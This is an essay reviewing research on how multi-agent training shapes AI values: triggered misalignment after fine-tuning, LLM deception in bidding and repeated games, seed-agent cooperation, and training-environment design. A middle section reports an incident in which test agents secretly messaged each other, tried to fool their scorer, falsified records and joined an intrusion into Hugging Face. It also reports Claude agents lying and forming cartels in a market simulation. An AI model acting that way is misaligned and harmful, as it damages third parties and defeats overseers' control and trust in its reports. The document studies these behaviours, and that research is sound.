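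OpenAI's data suggest that good conduct is only partly a single trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of many OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.1, which is very weak but more than chance would produce. If one disposition determined all the scores, a model that did well on one test should do well on the rest.

### Dispositions that wait for a cue

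A model can also keep a bad disposition that ordinary tests never trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When asked about a fishing trip instead, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time.

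The same happened with insecure code. Mixing it with ordinary helpful conversations kept misaligned answers below 0.4 percent on the standard questions, even when nine-tenths of the examples were insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, a model whose training data was only one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time. Some models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained such cues.

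Another remedy, which Anthropic has used on its own models, is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, so that it does not learn to see itself as a cheat. This too prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions. However, prompts that resembled the permission could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker, but still present, when a model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

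These results fit the shard theorists' view that values are influences that become active in particular contexts. They also complicate the transfer test, because a new setting may lack the cue that activates what an agent has learned. For a model trained in games, repeated rounds, payoffs and hidden roles could act as cues. He and colleagues used customer-service dialogues, which contain none of these cues, to test whether hidden-role games had lasting effects. They could therefore have missed habits that would return in a negotiation or an auction.

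## Groups of language models observed without retraining

When researchers put trained language models together, a habit the models already had, but which appears only when the prompt contains the right cue, can look like something the new setting created. Apart from one specially trained agent in one study, the models below keep the same parameters throughout. Their behaviour changes only because of the text they read, such as a record of earlier rounds, instructions they have revised or messages from other agents.

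Experiments without retraining mainly show what behaviour an environment elicits from a model rather than what values it instils. If agents lie in an auction, they could already lie, and the auction made lying more likely. The distinction is not completely sharp, because an agent that keeps its notes may carry a rule like "never trust a first offer" into its next task, where the rule works much like a value. However, deleting the notes removes the rule without the further training needed to remove a disposition stored in the parameters.

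An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donation game over several generations. Agents could see how their partners had recently behaved. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Cooperation grew in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not in groups of GPT-4o. The rules were the same for both models, so the difference must have come from the models.

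### Deception before and after reflection

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception emerges spontaneously when agents compete and revise their strategies. The team wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client, which chose a winner after reading only the bidders' public statements. It also played an auditor, which compared those statements with the profiles.

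Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made bids, reflected once on the result, rewrote their own instructions and bid again. The table shows averages across the six models when the prompt did not mention deception.

| | Before reflection | After reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
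| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

Deception was common from the start. Depending on the model, 84 to 94 percent of sessions contained a falsehood before any reflection, and 90 to 98 percent did afterwards. Reflection increased the number of false claims by only about a tenth, while wins rose more than sixfold, so much of the improvement probably came from something other than deception. For example, the agents may have learned ordinary salesmanship, because they saw their rival's bid before reflecting.

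The setting also had none of the conditions that keep signals honest in mathematical models, because the client could not check a claim, never received the work and never dealt with the same bidder again. The low initial win rate suggests that the scenarios put the tested bidders at a disadvantage, in which case telling the truth would often have lost them the contract.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. A single round of reflection cannot show this. Their honesty results are also hard to interpret. When they told agents to favour honest strategies, Gemini won every contract, yet the auditor counted more than five false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, another model, compared with about 3.7 when agents reflected freely. Either the guidance failed to make these agents honest, or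 the count measures something besides lying, such as how much an agent talks.

The researchers also took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen won every new contract with a strategy guided towards deception and 67 percent with one guided towards honesty. Agents that had not reflected won only 11 to 22 percent.

### Promises in repeated games

Deceivers have more reason to be honest if they must face the same partners again. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then acted. The table shows how often agents acted differently from what they had announced in groups where every agent was the same model.

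| Model | Game with the fewest broken announcements | Game with the most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% (reward depends on the lowest effort) | 97% (sharing a restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% (shared fishery) | 99% (a bar that is fun only if under half go) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (reward depends on the lowest effort) | 62% (one member must pay or all lose) |

With differences this large, one test of promise-keeping is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another game. Breaking an announcement can also be cooperative. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but each earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and only 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT and Llama agents broke their word about equally often, but only the Llama agents cooperated. GPT agents usually announced the cheap meal and ordered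 the expensive one, earning 2 points each. Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99.

With experience, Claude agents became more honest in the restaurant game. They broke every announcement in the first round, only 6 percent in the second, and 12 to 28 percent in later rounds. GPT agents instead became less honest in the game where one member has to pay, breaking 10 percent of announcements at first and more than a third by the middle of the game.

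Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the restaurant game, agents of both models at first promised to order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned only 2 points each.

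A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to follow their announcements and so scored much worse, averaging 0.02 points per round to their 2.62. The gap remained after ten rounds. A group's behaviour therefore depends on how its members interpret one another, which testing each model alone would not reveal.

Where agents broke their word most often, their private plans had usually described the deception in advance. However, the planning prompt told each agent to maximise its outcome, then asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

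### One trained agent among four others

A single antisocial agent was enough to ruin a shared fishery. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one cooperative agent could improve a group. Two teams of five played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each team discussed every move before voting on it. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The stakes are higher in three of the ten rounds.

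Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B to imitate a larger model's arguments for cooperating. When they grouped this "seed agent" with four unmodified copies, the team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent.

The seed agent's arguments accounted for much of the increase, since the team cooperated 38 percent of the time when the seed could state its vote but give no reasons. But a copy trained on unrelated reasoning problems also raised cooperation, to 41 percent. Adding more such copies did not raise it further, whereas teams made up entirely of cooperative seeds cooperated 95.6 percent of the time. Cooperative training clearly matters, but part of a single seed's effect may have come from adding a different kind of agent, or from chance.

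The effect also varied with the game's story. In a smaller set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent when the teams were requesting computer chips, but only from 32 to 36 percent when they were setting tariffs.

A seed trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation in a group of Llama agents from 62 to 13 percent. The cooperative seed's training examples favoured cooperation whatever the other team did and left out retaliation, so a team that adopts this approach may be easy to exploit, as the unconditional cooperators trained on joint payoffs were.

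Hsing and colleagues also replaced the seeds with unmodified agents in teams that had reached high cooperation. Cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 percent in one-seed teams and from 100 to 82.5 percent in three-seed teams. The agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so that record of cooperation may be enough to explain the cooperation that remained. A new game without the record would better test whether the agents had acquired a lasting norm.

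In the paper's Sugarscape experiment, agents in a simulated world needed both sugar and spice and had to trade to survive. The 100 trained agents completed 91.5 percent of their trades, while the 100 unmodified agents completed 21.6 percent, even though all 200 were instructed to exploit their partners. The comparison shows how training carried over to a new game, not how one agent influenced others. It is some evidence that the trained agents had a disposition that lasted beyond its original setting, but trading also helped them survive, so they may have just been better at the game.

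Cooperation spread much less in Sugarscape. Neutral agents completed about 35 percent of trades among themselves when there were no trained agents, 30 percent when two-fifths of the population were trained, and 38 percent when half were. Agents talk in pairs, so a persuasive agent reaches only one listener at a time. Neutral agents whose early trades failed also became more selfish, which made later trades harder.

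### Agents that found one another

Researchers assembled the groups in these experiments, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed by accident while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages and files, and exchanged more than 70,000. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

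OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Errors in the test made many of its tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat by fooling the program that scored them. Most of these agents joined the intrusion to try to learn how that program worked.

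The agents wrongly believed that this program would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, but the falsifications investigators found were small trials. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the intrusion. Many recognised that it was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third asked the group whether it could email a real person for access to data, but gave up the idea when another agent objected. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

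The agents also helped one another with no clear benefit to their own tasks. They shared discoveries freely, and some passed on their notes as their computing budgets ran out. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent handed its work to a successor with more resources, and the successor then assigned jobs to others.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test. This fits the definition of cooperation, but several volunteers thought they had already failed and so had little to lose, and others agreed only after agents acting as recruiters pressured them. Their help also went mostly toward cheating.

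The group developed rules, such as asking others to leave shared equipment alone or giving them a chance to veto a plan. Agents often followed these rules, although one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

### Where the behaviour came from

Brennan and colleagues describe what these agents did together during the incident, but write that the observations "do not establish how the agents acquired their behavior", a question outside the scope of the investigation. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not run. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent, to analyze the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

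Training is one possible source of this behaviour. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI blames part of it on training agents to work under other agents' direction, which may have taught them to defer to the group. Agents were also leaving each other notes as early as May, during training on tasks that should have been impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). If those notes helped agents earn reward, training could have strengthened the habit, but the public accounts do not show whether it did.

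Other explanations don't require such training. The agents were mostly copies of one model working on similar problems, so a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped them all. They may also have drawn on pretraining text about teams and hackers.

The high rate of participation also does not show how a typical agent would behave, because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Nobody has reported a comparison in which the same agents had solvable tasks or no way to communicate, so the effects of frustration cannot yet be separated from those of contact with other agents.

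Comparing models with different training can show more directly how training affects behaviour. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both kinds of training out for Claude Opus 4.8.

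## Designing multi-agent training environments

Leaving out two kinds of training changed how Claude Opus 4.8 behaved in a simulated market. Developers who train agents together make many other choices that could matter as much. They decide whose points count as reward, which agents interact, whether agents can check one another's claims, which agents can punish others, how scarce resources are, and the order of the training stages.

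*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a general plan to train an agent in a world that rewards cooperation, honesty and corrigibility (letting people correct it), imitating the pressures that made humans cooperative. Developers would also use tools to inspect the agent's network. In the essay series *Shaping safer goals*, Ngo makes more specific proposals but calls them "speculative brainstorming" and is not confident in any of them.

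### Whose payoff counts

Sharing rewards is the most direct way to teach cooperation. Suppose each player's reward in the donation game includes a share s of the partner's points. Giving then changes the giver's reward by −1 + 3s, so a learner should give, even to a stranger, whenever s is above 1/3.

Shared rewards may teach agents to give to everyone, as happened with the language models trained on joint rewards. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) also reports that simulated agents trained on their group's average reward generally did worse among unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their own reward. A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and an idle agent is still rewarded for its companions' work. But the best degree of sharing depends on the game. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, only agents with shared rewards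 did significantly better than agents that acted at random.

Ngo adds that shared rewards would not stop agents from wanting resources, because resources also help an agent to benefit others.

### Who meets whom, and how often

Agents that meet repeatedly should learn to return favours, and public records of past behaviour should extend this to strangers. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two arrangements with two others, using six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models played four social dilemmas, each prompted to maximise its own points.

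- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80 percent after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners changed every round, but players saw a record of their new partner's past moves. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, players could let a program choose for them, and they knew its plan in advance.
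- With contracts, players could agree on binding payments that depended on what each of them did.

In the table, 0% means the models earned what they would if they all defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if they all cooperated fully. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which the models that earned the most became more common.

| Arrangement | Mixed group of six models | After selection |
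| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repetition favored cooperation, as the theory predicts. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points, mutual defection earned 1, and a lone defector earned 3. Defecting once therefore gained a player 1 point. But if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player lost 1 point in each later round, and could expect four more rounds. Selection then made cooperation more common, because models that defected at the wrong moments earned less and died out.

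The poor result for reputation is more surprising. The models nearly always defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues proved that reputation with the fuller record can sustain cooperation if future rounds are likely enough. However, universal defection is also stable, and the proof does not establish which of the two a group will reach.

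The models mostly cited their own gain as the reason to cooperate, and they defected when nothing made cooperation worthwhile, so these results do not show that they valued cooperation. The experiment also involved no training, so it cannot show what the models would learn from long experience under each arrangement.

Designers usually prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by training them with many partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead trained each agent with copies of itself in many environments. In their simplest game, two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. A pair that always trains in the same layout may settle on a convention, such as red goes up and blue goes down, which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions changed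 every game, no such convention worked, and agents had to respond to where their partner was going. With new partners in a new layout, these agents scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 that perfect responses would have earned.

The same approach worked in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. Agents trained with varied partners in a single kitchen scored nothing in 100 new kitchens, while agents trained in varied kitchens did well. Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents. The agents trained in varied kitchens scored lower than the best specialists, which had trained in the test kitchens, but people rated the varied-kitchen agents as better partners and bumped into them less.

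The cooks' habit of getting out of a partner's way looks like a simple norm that transfers, but they shared all their rewards, so neither could gain by cheating the other. Training in varied environments probably helps agents generalise whatever the reward reinforces, including harmful behaviour. Jha and colleagues raise the possibility that a similar method could produce machines able to harm people they have never met.

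### Checks on claims and power to punish

Lying should become a losing strategy if agents can sometimes check what others tell them. The mathematical models support this, and the robots that misled their rivals could not punish false signals. But agents also learn which kinds of deception the checks miss. Models trained on hidden-role games moved from false statements to accusations that nobody could disprove. A designer should therefore also penalise misleading hints and omissions, though these are much harder to detect automatically. None of the four training studies with language models varied how often listeners could check a claim, so the evidence for adding checks is mostly indirect.

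Agents that can punish one another can enforce useful norms, but also pointless ones, such as a taboo on harmless berries. Mediators and contracts avoid some of this trouble because they do not rely on agents volunteering to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then earns 1 point instead of 3 and the cooperator earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

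A mediator can achieve much the same result without payments. It cooperates for both players if both use it, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Neither player can do better by refusing to use it.

In *CoopEval*, each model proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group voted on the proposals. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case. Mediation did somewhat worse because two of the weaker models often failed to use the mediator the group had chosen.

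Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use the same tools to collude against outsiders. Contracts also make cooperation in an agent's own interest, so an agent can cooperate perfectly under a contract without learning to cooperate when there is none.

### How scarce resources are

Making food scarce to teach restraint or sharing can have the opposite effect. Under scarcity, the apple-gathering agents learned to shoot each other and the chest-opening agents learned to hoard keys. By contrast, scarcity encouraged helping in the simulated parents and infants because food was worth more to the infants, who were close relatives. Whether scarcity encourages sharing therefore depends on how much the giver loses, how much the recipient gains, and whether the giver has a reason to care about that gain.

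Varying the supply during training seems safer than fixing it at one level. Moving the coin in a few levels greatly reduced the habit of running past it, and occasional surpluses of keys might have weakened the habit of hoarding them. The extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on social habits.

### Instructions that oppose an agent's motives

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo mainly proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often oppose what the agents already want. For example, a person might tell a hungry forager to walk away from ripe fruit. If instructions always led to food, an agent that only wanted food would earn the same reward as an obedient one. Ngo would also include some instructions that people would not want an agent to follow in the real world, so that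 only obedience reliably earns reward. Ngo uses "obedience" to mean following the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording.

The objection that agents might obey only as a means to survive or gather resources applies here too. Ngo replied that, besides starting early, designers can give instructions that directly oppose an agent's first motives, which is much harder to do when training it to run a company. Ngo agreed that the concern remained.

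The reply only partly succeeds. An instruction to leave the fruit exposes an agent that wants food now, but not one that obeys in order to get more food later, and the large reward for obeying makes that plan a good one. Another commenter pointed out that any agent could climb a tree and shout "bring food". Agents would then learn to distrust every instruction that did not match the exact format people used in training, and might ignore people who gave instructions differently.

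Ngo also suggested separating planners from workers. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. A worker shares the planner's reward but never sees the instructions, so it has to rely on the planner's short commands. The instructions change partway through, and each worker serves many planners. This should teach the worker to keep following their commands instead of pursuing its own goal.

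Designers could also make coordination more valuable by setting tasks that require large groups to act together, and by providing a permanent written record, which could make learning from others more useful than working everything out alone. Agents might then start to punish disobedience themselves.

Ngo recognised that all of this could teach agents to obey other AI systems rather than people. The worry seems realistic, because agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI partly blames their conduct on training them to work under other agents' direction.

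### The order of the stages

Ngo ranks four kinds of training from most to least dangerous: competition among many agents, general tasks in a large simulation, limited tasks such as games, and answering questions. The more dangerous kinds may also produce general intelligence fastest. Ngo therefore proposes starting with competition and moving to simpler, safer settings as the agent becomes more capable.

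Moving an agent from competitive training to safer settings relies on two guesses. The first is that learning in safer settings is slow mainly at the start, so an agent that already understands the world can keep improving there by answering hard questions. The second is that the agent will not keep the motives it acquired while competing, which conflicts with Ngo's argument that early motives tend to survive. Ngo suggests that before each move to a safer setting, researchers find and remove the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals, which would require tools for locating them.

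Developers of language models have used the opposite order, training models first to predict text and then to act on long tasks, sometimes alongside other agents. That order avoids an early period of competition, but it puts the riskiest lessons last, when they can overwrite earlier ones. After training agents for 3 billion steps in varied kitchens, Jha and colleagues gave some of them another 100 million steps in a single kitchen. Those agents improved there but became worse in new kitchens. They lost skill, and values may behave differently. Still, mixing earlier examples into later stages is an easy precaution, and it reduced rule-breaking in the small networks that Brennan and colleagues trained.

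### Familiar worlds, unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot* tests agents with unfamiliar partners in the worlds used for training. It has more than 50 worlds and more than 250 test scenarios. Developers can train agents in the worlds as much as they like, but the partners in the scenarios stay hidden until the test.

In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them, to test whether their cooperation survives newcomers. In others, the tested agents are the visitors, as when four tested agents that prefer red berries join twelve others that plant green ones. Each colour slows the growth of the others, so the field ripens fastest when one colour dominates, and the outnumbered visitors do best to accept the local convention.

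The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, usually scaled so that 0 corresponds to acting at random and 1 to an agent trained on the test scenario itself. These scores can mislead. In a game called Coins, the trained agents seemed to do well only because random play did very badly, and none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, a random agent beat all the trained ones because it mostly stayed out of its skilled partners' way.

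A high score also does not show that an agent treats others well, since an agent can earn points by exploiting them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' rewards as well. A test of values needs that measure more than it needs the agent's own score.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Concordia contest, which applied the same idea to language models. Twenty-five teams wrote programs to guide the same small model, Gemma 2, through situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. The final test used 14 new scenarios, some with new partners.

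The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five entries clearly beat a simple agent that the organisers included for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had tailored their programs to those scenarios.

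Gemma 2 is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The drop in scores from practice to test is the more lasting finding. Smith and colleagues also scored agents on whether they found opportunities for mutual gain, but a clever selfish agent would find them too.

### Sealed worlds

Jacob Cannell proposed a more ambitious test in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). Human-level agents would grow up in a simulated world where they would have to cooperate and compete to survive. They would not know the world was simulated, and ideally would have no concept of a simulation. The world would have no computers, and magic would stand in for technology so that agents could still be inventive and gain dangerous powers.

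In one version, the agent that wins the most power must finally choose between dying to bring all the others back to life with lasting power and ruling forever at their expense. Human judges would score its conduct throughout, and the agents would never learn the scores. Cannell would also let the losing agents choose which winner's world they would rather live in.

Much of the difficulty is in designing the agents' beliefs. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be good, so Cannell wants worlds without such religions, or with gods who judge something unrelated to kindness.

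The main objection is that good conduct in such a world may not carry over to ours. A simulated village could show whether an agent is cruel to its neighbours but not how it treats distant strangers, and a poor world might not bring out ambitions that a rich one would. Another weakness of Cannell's plan is that it mainly tests designs for agents, not individual agents. Developers would take a design that had produced altruistic agents in a simulated magical kingdom and use it to train a new agent in the real world. If environments shape values, the new agent could develop different ones.

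The agents never see the scores, but the scores would still influence training indirectly because developers would keep the designs that scored well. After enough rounds, they might select designs that merely look altruistic to the judges. Language models raise a more immediate problem because their training data describes simulations and safety tests, and Cannell warned that agents with this knowledge could spoil the test.

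### A worked example

Suppose a designer wants agents to share food with the hungry and to be honest about their hunger. Agents forage in pairs. Each day, one agent, chosen at random, finds a spare fruit worth 1 point to itself. The fruit is worth 3 points to the partner if the partner is hungry, which happens on half the days, and 0.5 points if not. The partner says whether it is hungry, and the finder decides whether to give it the fruit.

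| Choice | Setting | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Own points plus 0 to 30 percent of the partner's | Helps agents discover sharing, but never makes a single gift worthwhile by itself |
| Meetings | 90 percent chance of another day together, then a new partner | Gives agents a reason to return favours |
| Checks | The finder can see whether the partner has eaten on 30 percent of days | Makes false claims risky |
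| Sanctions | Agents can stop sharing but cannot fine or attack | Limits the harm a bad norm can do |
| Scarcity | The share of hungry days varies from 25 to 75 percent between worlds | Discourages habits that suit only one level of supply |
| Order | Every later stage includes some days from earlier ones | Slows the loss of what agents have learned |

When both partners share, an agent has a one-in-four chance each day of giving, which loses it 1 point, and a one-in-four chance of receiving, which gains it 3, for an average gain of 0.5 points a day. It can expect nine more days with its partner. For an agent that counts only its own points, refusing once therefore saves 1 point but loses an expected 4.5 if the partner stops sharing.

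Lying does not pay either. If the finder checks with probability v, a false claim of hunger gains 0.5 points when it succeeds and loses 4.5 when it fails. The expected result is

0.5(1 − v) − 4.5v

which is negative if v is above 10 percent. When only a quarter of days are hungry, the threshold rises to about 18 percent, still below the 30 percent in the table.

A selfish agent that plans ahead would therefore share and tell the truth in this world. So the designer can't tell from good conduct during training whether an agent is selfish or generous, and needs tests in which selfish and generous agents would choose differently.

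| Test | If sharing is a strategy | If sharing is a value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One day with a hungry stranger | Keeps the fruit | Gives it |
| A partner that gives whatever happens | Takes without giving back | Still gives when the partner is hungry |
| No checks on claims | Claims to be hungry when it is not | Tells the truth |
| Water to divide instead of fruit | Shares only if it gains | Shares with the thirsty |
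| Further training with a new partner every day | Stops once it learns that refusing has no consequences | Continues for longer |

The first test works only if the agent knows that there will be no second day. The designer could teach agents to recognize this beforehand, while they forage alone. A sign would appear when an agent is about to move away, and agents would learn not to plant a seedling that bears fruit only later. The sign would never appear while they trained in pairs. If an agent sees the sign during the test, plants nothing and still gives the stranger its fruit, it knows the meeting is the last and gives anyway. An agent that plants a seedling as usual has probably missed the sign, and may be giving out of habit. The third test needs a similar control to show that the agent knows the checks have stopped.

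For the last test, the designer could train a second population in the same world as a comparison, with each agent receiving half of its partner's points as reward, so that every gift to a hungry partner is immediately worthwhile. If both populations share equally often at the end of training, the designer can then reward all agents only for their own points, give them a new partner every day, and count how many games pass before sharing falls by half. A third population, trained with the original rewards but a new partner every day from the start, would show whether repeated meetings had taught sharing.

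Some refusals should not count against an agent. If the agent that finds the fruit is starving too, the fruit is worth as much to it as to its partner, and even a generous agent might keep it. An agent may also fail the water test because it has not learned to pour or cannot recognise thirst. But if it pours water for itself, responds to thirst when it gains by doing so, and still gives none to a thirsty stranger, then it learned at most to value sharing fruit. The designer could add tools and shelter to the training worlds and reserve water for the next test.
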